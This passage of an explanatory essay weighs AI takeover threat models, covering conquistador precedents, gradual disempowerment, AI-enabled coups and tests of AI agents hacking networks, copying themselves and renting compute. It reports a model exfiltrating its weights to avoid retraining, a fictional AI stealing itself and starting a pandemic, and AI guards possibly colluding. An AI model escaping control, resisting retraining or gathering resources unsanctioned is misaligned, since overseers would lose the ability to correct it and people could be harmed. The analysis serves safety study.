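Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in Grace's discussion, was more sceptical about how anyone would get so far ahead. He argued that if a team with a billion dollars became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armies, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob them, and that a decisive lead would probably need a rapid jump in capability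 that surprised most of the world. Another participant replied that an AI need not outproduce anybody, since it could steal what others made and stop its opponents from cooperating. He gave the example of the Italian mafia, which runs businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts the rest.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Christiano's arithmetic assumes that whoever takes over has to outweigh everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued from history that this is wrong. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he described three early sixteenth-century expeditions in which small forces beat much larger states without anything like overwhelming technology.

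Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. His expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him. He defeated it and took the survivors into his army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán drove him out with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, where people were already considering rebellion, and raised a general revolt. When he attacked the capital again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

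Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and gave orders through him for months. Pizarro then killed the emperor and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He also depended on local allies, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

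Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors succeeded because they had somewhat better technology and were more cunning. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, he doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards and Portuguese had experience of arriving in strange countries and exploiting local quarrels, while their opponents had never dealt with such visitors. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. An AI takeover might likewise look like a war between human factions, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

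Matthew Barnett, replying to the essay, objected that disease was the main reason the conquest succeeded. He cited Jared Diamond's account in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* that smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir around 1526, causing the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett estimated that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Disease gave Europeans no such advantage in Africa, and they conquered little of the continent until the late nineteenth century.

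Kokotajlo answered that even after losing nine tenths of their people, the empires would have outnumbered the invaders many times over. Barnett thought this missed the point, because a state that has lost nine tenths of its people has also lost its chain of command. Kokotajlo then estimated that closer to half had died by the time of the conquests. He argued that the Black Death was comparable, and he didn't think it had let small bands of adventurers take over European governments. He had briefly added a caveat to his essay limiting its lesson to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories.

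The sequence of events partly supports the argument. Cortés had captured an emperor and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the Aztecs, so his diplomacy didn't depend on the disease. But he lost the capital and retook it only after the epidemic. Pizarro arrived after disease and civil war had already weakened the Incas. Afonso had neither advantage, but he captured ports rather than empires. So none of the three expeditions is a clear case of a small force conquering a large, healthy state.

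The cases also come from a biased sample. Kokotajlo guesses that half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Before he had heard of Afonso, he predicted that he would find a third conqueror, which gives his argument some support. But the three cases are not independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

Historical work on the conquest makes the Spaniards look less masterful. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* was cited in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk to support the point that Mexico's peoples were already hostile to one another and looking for allies against the strongest power among them. In the early years the Spaniards mostly left local rulers in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. We should also be careful with stories of cunning Spaniards and gullible natives, because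 Spaniards wrote many of them. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish accounts portray native people as childlike to present the conquest as a just war. Kokotajlo's explanation relies on a difference in cunning that such accounts would exaggerate.

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru support both sides of the dispute over whether dangerous AI needs human cooperation. Small forces defeated large states, and an attempt to arrest Cortés gave him more soldiers. But Spaniards were only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán, and Cortés would have lost if the rest had gone home. His allies knew they were helping him against the Aztecs but did not foresee that he would rule them afterwards. Some city-states joined him and then left, so for a time they could withdraw their help. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler in Peru, withdrew his too late. He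 escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital.

Tlaxcala might have sided with the Spanish even if its leaders had foreseen Spanish rule. It received favoured treatment under that rule, which its leaders may have preferred to Aztec domination. A company or government losing to its rivals could similarly accept an AI's help, knowing that doing so was dangerous.

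### Whether intelligence brings control

*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that humans have vastly more power than their ancestors, though their brains are only somewhat larger and more complex. Davis replied that the much greater brain growth before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also expected an AI to compare to humans as a man does to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse.

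MIRI puts more weight on speed. It asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people and so do about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up as much. But it expects a superintelligence to plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and to work with tiny machines or microbes, which can be tested faster. Kraus agrees that such methods could speed up research a great deal, but thinks the microscopic self-copying factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story might be very hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

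In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus sees each obstacle Sable overcomes as a point where people could have stopped it. Its developers might have taken warning signs seriously and guarded the model better, and the laboratories might have tightened their security. In the book's *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction". They accept that any particular path quickly becomes unlikely as details are added, but argue that many paths lead to the same outcome. Similarly, people can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

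But almost all of these paths need an unmonitored copy of the model, computers to run it on, money, and people or robots to act for it. Keeping any one of these from the AI would block many paths at once, including some that nobody has thought of. In the chess comparison, both sides also start with equal pieces, whereas a newly built AI has few resources unless people supply them or it can steal them. Stockfish would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and pawns. MIRI replies that the real world offers far more possible moves than chess does, which favours the better player. This is a strong argument that an AI could find attacks nobody has imagined, but a weaker argument that it could get past a defence protecting something every attack needs.

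### Rival systems and forewarned governments

Kraus argues that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, it might face billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. Cheap models could check its outputs and emails around the clock for signs of a plot. Karnofsky thinks a similar objection fails if the AI systems have different aims from ours and are willing to cooperate against us, because then only the total strength of each side matters. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the other agents to collude, and the AI Futures Project raised the same worry about using AI to guard AI.

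Rivals can cooperate against a third party without liking each other. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of the Scramble for Africa, in which competing European states divided the continent by negotiation. Kokotajlo notes that the conquistadors fought and betrayed one another throughout their campaigns and still won. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Much would depend on whether the AI guards were copies of the system they guarded, since copies would probably share its faults. Models trained by different companies on different data would be less likely to fail together.

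Governments might also see the danger coming. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved when the book came out. Yet in the story nobody tests it seriously for safety, no meaningful regulation exists, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found these assumptions implausible even in 2025. By 2026 at least one government institute was testing leading models for dangerous behavior, though its July test failed to contain some of it.

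Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warnings would help much, because "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says it would take a whole book to assess such a sweeping claim. MIRI argues more specifically that finding out a system is dangerous doesn't make it safe, that a careless company can carry on if a careful one stops, and that shutting AI down becomes more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it. Anyone relying on governments to respond to warnings therefore has to show that they would notice the warnings and act together and in time.

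### How large the gap must be

MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to the best. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* called Go an unusual case. The critic said that AI did not vastly outstrip people in chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming as soon as it could do those tasks. A defender of the essay granted that its wording was hyperbolic, but thought that people usually can't compete after a few years.

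If AI systems about as good as people at software, research and computer security exist for some time before much stronger ones, defenders can use them too. Defenders can also study how these systems misbehave and improve security before the stronger ones arrive. The critic thought that a three-year gap would make a takeover about a third as likely.

Another participant compared this to a city raising a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, and however much its keepers learn while it is small, it will eventually be able to burn the city, and what they have learned must then work the first time. The critic agreed that no method removes all the risk at that point, but denied that failure is therefore likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic worried more about an AI that was already working against its keepers, because it might behave badly only once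 it could win, so its good behaviour until then would tell them very little.

Karnofsky's version requires the AI copies to be numerous, share an aim and coordinate better than the people opposing them, but it doesn't require each copy to be much more capable than a person. Grace noted in 2014 that an AI project gets most of its progress from the rest of the world until it does most of its own improving, which would suggest that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Kokotajlo thinks a slight lead could still be enough to take power, as it was for Cortés, even in a world full of other AI systems. If he's right, a small lead would be most dangerous where people are already divided and some would accept help from almost anyone.

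## The view that people will hand over control without being forced

An AI that already runs an electricity grid doesn't need to break into one, so some writers agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that people will give AI most of its power. They don't find this reassuring, because they expect people to hand over power because they benefit from doing so, and to find later that they can't take it back. In terms of the three tests, the AI needs people's cooperation and people mostly know they are giving it, but they can't withdraw it in time.

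MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* states this view most bluntly. Its author expects superintelligent systems to end up running much of the economy and infrastructure because people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically". The essay has a single author and doesn't speak for the whole institute, which is better known for arguing that an AI would seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss of control that doesn't require any AI to seek power.

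### Systems too useful to leave out

The MIRI essay argues that optimists confuse what people could do with what they probably will do. Optimists say that people won't let AI into crucial systems, or will keep it under control if they do. If it starts acting on its own, people will remove it, and if they can't, they will shut down whole sections of the economy before it is too late. The essay accepts that all of this is physically possible. But hackers could also choose to leave a bank alone, and no security consultant would advise the bank to count on it.

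In the author's view, the first assurance has already failed. Early safety researchers argued about how strictly developers would isolate a powerful AI. Some imagined a machine with no network connection and a single text channel to trusted staff. Developers instead trained their models on the internet and let them write and run code, and customers connected the models to their tools and databases. They did this because it worked. In 2016 Google used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Giving up a saving like that feels like a loss to a company that relies on it.

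A system able to threaten all of humanity would presumably be the most capable one available, and companies use the most capable system they can get for anything that makes money. So the author expects the dangerous system to be running many important services before anyone agrees that it is dangerous. AI also makes switching to a better model cheaper, because it can convert the old data and software itself.

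This argument holds only if AI is widely used before it becomes dangerous, and that might not happen. A laboratory can keep its strongest model to itself, and hospitals and utilities adopt new tools slowly. If new models went from harmless to dangerous within a few months, most hospitals and utilities would still be running an older one. But a utility already running the older model might need only a software update to install the new one.

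### What careful firms lose

The essay next describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation, asks the AI to explain it and runs tests where the explanation is unclear. The other does whatever its AI recommends. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm earns much more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. A superintelligent AI's plan for curing cancer could also be so strange and complicated that reviewers couldn't follow it, and people would have to choose between that plan and a worse one they could check.

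Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure throughout the economy. They add that employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which mostly don't apply to AI systems. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer people able to check the machines' work.

How fast firms that drop human review take over a market depends on how much the review slows growth. Suppose these firms start with 10% of the market and grow 15% a year, while the rest grow 5%. After *t* years, the ratio of their business to that of the other firms is (10/90) × (1.15/1.05)^*t*. They reach half the market when this ratio is 1, which takes ln 9 / ln(1.15/1.05), or about 24 years. If they grow 50% a year instead, it takes about 6 years.

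| Years | Careless firms' share if they grow 15% a year | Share if they grow 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 15% | 40% |
| 10 | 22% | 80% |
| 20 | 41% | 99% |

These growth rates are only illustrative, but they suggest the size of the gap matters a great deal, because a legislature can do a lot in 24 years but may do very little in 6.

The example also leaves out accidents. Suppose each careless firm has a chance *p* of destroying itself in any year. As a group, careless firms grow on average by a factor of 1.15 × (1 − *p*), so their advantage disappears once *p* reaches about 9%. If they grew by 50% a year instead of 15%, *p* would have to reach 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor's natural check on careless delegation therefore works only where carelessness often destroys the firm itself.

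If a rule requires every firm to keep human review, no firm can grow faster by dropping it. Careful firms would have good reason to lobby for such a rule. But if the rule applies in only one country, firms abroad can still grow faster by dropping review, and that country would grow more slowly than countries without the rule.

Armies face a similar problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect commanders to conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper. Refusing to switch might even look irresponsible. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons, since even an enemy's officers could be less dangerous than a fully autonomous arsenal. Such a treaty would be the military equivalent of the rule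 that binds every firm, but it would be hard to police because software is much harder to inspect than missiles.

### Why a shutdown needs agreement

If people adopt AI and then lose control of it, they still have the assurance that they can turn it off. The MIRI essay cites the sequels to Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which people deal with a threat by briefly shutting down the interstellar internet. Officials explain the plan, everyone agrees on a time, and they do it. The author finds such easy coordination harder to believe than the novels' faster-than-light communication.

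No authority has the trust of both left and right, or of America, Europe, Russia and China together. A shutdown would hurt everyone immediately in order to prevent a disaster that many people wouldn't believe was coming. Experts would disagree too, because no clear line separates a safe system from a dangerous one, and some respected expert would always argue that one more step was fine.

People also lose more by giving up AI each time it improves. The author imagines a hospital that saves a hundred lives a week without AI and two hundred with it. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to a standard everyone recently accepted, but it would now look like letting a hundred patients die every week.

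This is a good argument about shutdowns that have to happen everywhere at once, but many useful interventions are smaller. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can turn it off without asking anyone's permission. The hospital might go back to last year's model instead of giving up AI altogether, and lose only the newer model's improvements. Broad agreement is necessary when many owners are running copies in many places, or when nobody knows which systems share the fault.

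The author also notes that advanced AI has nothing like an off switch. If a US president ordered every laboratory to shut down tomorrow, it isn't clear what would happen. But governments could fix this weakness in advance, and the author wants them to start building the means of coordination now.

### Power that rests on obedience

The view that institutions can refuse to help a dangerous AI relies on an old theory of politics. Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that tyrants stay in power because people serve them, not because of their guards and weapons, and that they would fall if people stopped. Two centuries later, David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this even to the most despotic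 and military governments, since an emperor can send soldiers against unarmed subjects but can't use force to make the soldiers themselves obey.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their citizens. A government that needed willing soldiers and educated workers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If Tilly is right, this reliance gives people a check on their rulers even where no constitution grants one.

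The theory assumes that rulers have to work through people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, questioned that assumption in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi. She argued that until now, anyone who wanted to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon has needed many people to cooperate, which has limited how extreme the project could be. She expects AI to remove that limit. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems loyal to him personally and then cancel elections. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into models and use them to seize control of government systems.

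Writers on the subject call this an AI-enabled coup. In the past, soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd and officials could refuse illegal orders, but machines built to be loyal would obey. Such a coup would be misuse rather than misalignment, and it might need only a handful of plotters to cooperate. How soon it becomes possible depends partly on when machines can do a soldier's physical work.

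Fujimoto and Benz give an example of how much one person's refusal can matter. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up to his leaders, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. One officer's decision is little evidence of how reliable people are in general, and Petrov was overruling a faulty machine rather than disobeying a tyrant. But he could disobey only because the Soviet Union had put a person in that role, whereas a fully automated system would have passed on the warning.

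### An economy, a state and a culture that don't need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the theory beyond rulers and subjects. People steer the economy, the state and culture deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of the steering is unintended. These systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and more or less willing to take part. Every large society has depended on people in this way, so it's easy to overlook how much that dependence matters.

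Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed at about 60% for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. An AI that could do nearly all mental work might leave them no other work to move to. Most income would then no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers need. Strikes would lose their force because employers could use AI instead.

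In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, they struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

States need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations. In contrast, rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might become similarly detached from its citizens. It could also use AI to watch them and break up protests before they grew.

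The comparison with oil supports only part of this argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive when a government has a large income that depends little on ordinary taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and no oil state shows what happens when a government needs its people for almost nothing.

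The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, increasingly to one another, so a harmful idea might survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues' example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is a weak example of culture escaping human control, because it spread at first through people who found it fascinating, but it does show that a pattern can pass from one company's model to another's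 without any developer intending it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even when a healthy state repairs a damaged economy, it can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can now buy food, but they depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on their taxes, so leverage shifts from them to the government. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI media gains power over what they read and hear. Companies can also use their wealth to weaken rules that would restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

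### Tasks, authority and ownership

People already use software that far outperforms them at particular jobs, and it hasn't taken power from them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists this as the key objection to the idea that people will lose control because AI is more capable than they are. A company can let a program route its lorries and still decide what to deliver and to whom. Chin and colleagues point out that people can keep control at a higher level while losing it at a lower one.

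But someone who hands over a task has to be able to tell how it is going. Chin and colleagues describe staying in control as repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Directors who rely on the AI's own reports, like the utility's board in the grid example, would keep their authority but have very little independent information to act on. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a series of individually reasonable decisions can weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions.

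AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He legally owns the company throughout, but many adults would like to run it for him, and he can't tell from interviews or references which of them are honest.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, grants that wages may disappear but points out that somebody will still own the machines. By default people own them, so people receive the income and can have AI invest it for them. If some AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't obviously force anyone to give property to AI. An owner who tells an AI to make as much money as it can, and never checks on it, can move as fast as the careless trading firm and still keep the profits.

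*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents called "A-corps", makes a related reply. It concedes that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and that AI might come to control a large part of the economy. In response, it proposes taxation, with the money going especially to people who lose their jobs, and relies on politics, arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that people will keep these rights, because they worry that governments will have less and less reason to respond to the public.

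The critic who stresses ownership expects power to end up with a few people rather than with AI. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and if their AI systems were trustworthy, those systems would warn them before they lost everything. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure comes from rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, so it is better treated as a ranking than an estimate. The critic seems right that Kulveit and colleagues do much better at explaining how most people would lose influence than how the last few would. But people who own little and rely on courts and elections for protection might feel much the same whether a few people kept power or nobody did.

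People can also keep formal power after losing real control. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, asked in an interview with Wilbin how kings who started with absolute power ended up as figureheads. British officials still act in the king's name without taking his orders. But English kings lost power to opponents who had soldiers and money of their own. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was later beheaded, and James II fled after a rival landed with troops. The comparison therefore suits an AI that commands force or wealth better than one that only gives advice.

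Voters might end up in the same position as the kings. Hadshar told Qureshi that she doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

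### Whether people would see it coming

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of control is less worrying than a sudden takeover, partly because it leaves time to respond. People would understand the problem better as it developed and could use AI to work on it. Only a few countries and companies lead the field, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which gives each of them a reason to keep its agreements. AI could help them draft those agreements and warn them truthfully about what would happen without one. The paper also argues that gradual disempowerment requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which may not be a stable condition. Developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems would either fix the misalignment or prove to be sabotaging the work. If they were sabotaging it, the danger would be the familiar one of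 AI seeking power.

Hadshar agrees that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, but gives several reasons people might fail to prevent it. Institutions that developed over centuries may be too slow. The deals that matter may be secret, and a war or mass unemployment could distract everyone. Many people with influence today would also be making a lot of money. She would like legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's, so they can at least follow what is happening.

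The critic also tried to build the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power but don't quite serve people's interests. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, and come to think it is fine for AI to spend resources on aims of its own. They also prefer AI that plays down the risks, and only a shrinking minority buys the truthful systems that remain available.

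Even people who wanted to know the truth might misread the early signs. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model of automation in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If something like that happened, workers would be earning more than ever in the last years when striking could still give them leverage.

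## Whether AI can get money, computing power and access without permission

Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise is that AI systems get resources only if people provide them. Researchers have tested parts of this premise by telling AI agents to copy themselves, rent machines and break into networks. The agents now succeed far more often than in early 2025, though mostly against targets with few defences.

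### What an escaped AI would need

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treats these agents as a distinct class of threat. To last, such an agent would need a working copy of itself, hardware to run it on, a way to pay for or steal that hardware, and enough time before anybody finds it.

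An open-weight model can download a copy of its own weights, the numbers that training produces. A closed model's weights sit on its developer's servers, so it would have to steal them. An agent built on a closed model could instead install an open model elsewhere and give it the same instructions. The open model would be weaker. In July 2026 AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The open model might also behave differently, since a model's aims depend on its training as well as its instructions. An AI that cared about its own aims might gain little from installing a system that didn't share them.

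An AI that can replicate may never try to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025. Models do sometimes try when the situation gives them a reason. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic working environments without directly telling them to replicate, and found that the risk of replication was widespread but depended heavily on context. In nearly all the tests below, researchers tell the AI what to do, so the results measure capability and can't show how often an AI would choose to escape.

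### Copying itself to another machine

AISI's main test of these skills is *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources and model weights, copying the weights onto new machines and keeping the copies running. The first five models AISI tested could rent machines from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers and to keep copies running for long.

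Success rates on a subset of the tasks then rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. AISI found that models did best at getting computing power and money, and worst at copying themselves and keeping access afterwards. But the tasks were simplified, and AISI used simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible. In December 2025, it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

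RepliBench also tests each skill separately, while an escaped AI would have to use them in sequence. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Ten independent attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about 75%. So a low success rate per attempt protects people only if failed attempts lead to the AI being caught.

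In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, told AI agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and succeeded in 33% of the remaining runs. The best open-weight model also reached 33%, and it needed only one A100, a common data-centre chip. The closed models in this experiment copied an open model's weights rather than their own.

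The open models could also keep spreading from one machine to the next. After a single instruction, one model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help.

Air and colleagues made their test easy. Every target had a simple flaw and no defences, stored the login details the agent needed, and had chips able to run the model. The agent was also given each target's address. On the open internet, it would first have to find such machines, and few servers have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, but they didn't test it at scale.

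### Breaking into a better-defended network

An AI that could get past good defences would have many more machines to choose from. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

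AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the simulated network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to do their own security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

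Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that make them refuse such work. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly with the test equipment. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. The result is strong evidence about what an AI can do once it is partly inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether it can get in from outside or stay hidden.

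The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

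Tests on real products suggest that strong defences still help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite, in tests involving real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17% of the Hard ones. An AI with such abilities would probably fail against the best-protected systems, but it wouldn't need to attack those just to find somewhere to run.

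People are already using AI to attack real organisations. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and the attacks stood out for their speed, persistence and low cost. These cases of misuse don't show AI acting for itself, but they do show that many real defences fail against such attacks. The July 2026 incident that affected Hugging Face is closer to AI acquiring resources for itself, because it began during a test of OpenAI's models.

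### What a copy costs to run

An escaped AI could avoid break-ins by renting machines like any other customer. Air and colleagues put the price of one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, and of two H100s, which their largest open model needed, at $5 to $8. The first two rows below are these prices multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. The third uses the hourly price AISI paid for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, about $10.90.

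| What the copy runs on | Cost per year | Copies that $100,000 a year supports | Copies that $1 million a year supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100, small open model | $8,760–17,520 | 5–11 | 57–114 |
| Two H100s, larger open model | $43,800–70,080 | 1–2 | 14–22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, as a paying customer | about $95,600 | 1 | 10 |

An income of $100,000, which a good remote programmer might earn, would therefore pay for only a handful of copies. The true cost could be much lower, because one machine can serve many agents at once. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI spent $1.19 on a network test that used 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra used about 73 million tokens in its median run. An agent working at that rate all year would use about 42 billion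 tokens, which would cost roughly $500 at DeepSeek's price. But the agent would then depend on a hosting company, which could close its account.

An AI can rent machines by the hour, so it doesn't need savings to start running more copies of itself. Any copy that earns more than its rent pays for itself, and the number of copies can rise until paid work runs out. Agents that can finish a day's software work should be able to earn $2 an hour, if somebody hires them.

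Competition makes it harder for an escaped AI to earn money through honest work. A legitimate business can rent the same model for the same price, so the price of any work the model does well should fall towards the cost of running it. An escaped copy would have to match that price while spending time on hiding, and without a legal identity or references. It could make a steady profit only where other sellers were slow to use AI, or where customers didn't care whom they were paying. Theft and fraud might therefore be more attractive than honest work, but they give victims a reason to look for the AI.

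RepliBench's results on obtaining money come from a short task with a simulated payment service. They are weak evidence that an AI agent could run a legitimate business, where it would need to find customers, deal with real suppliers, refunds and complaints, and stay in profit for a year.

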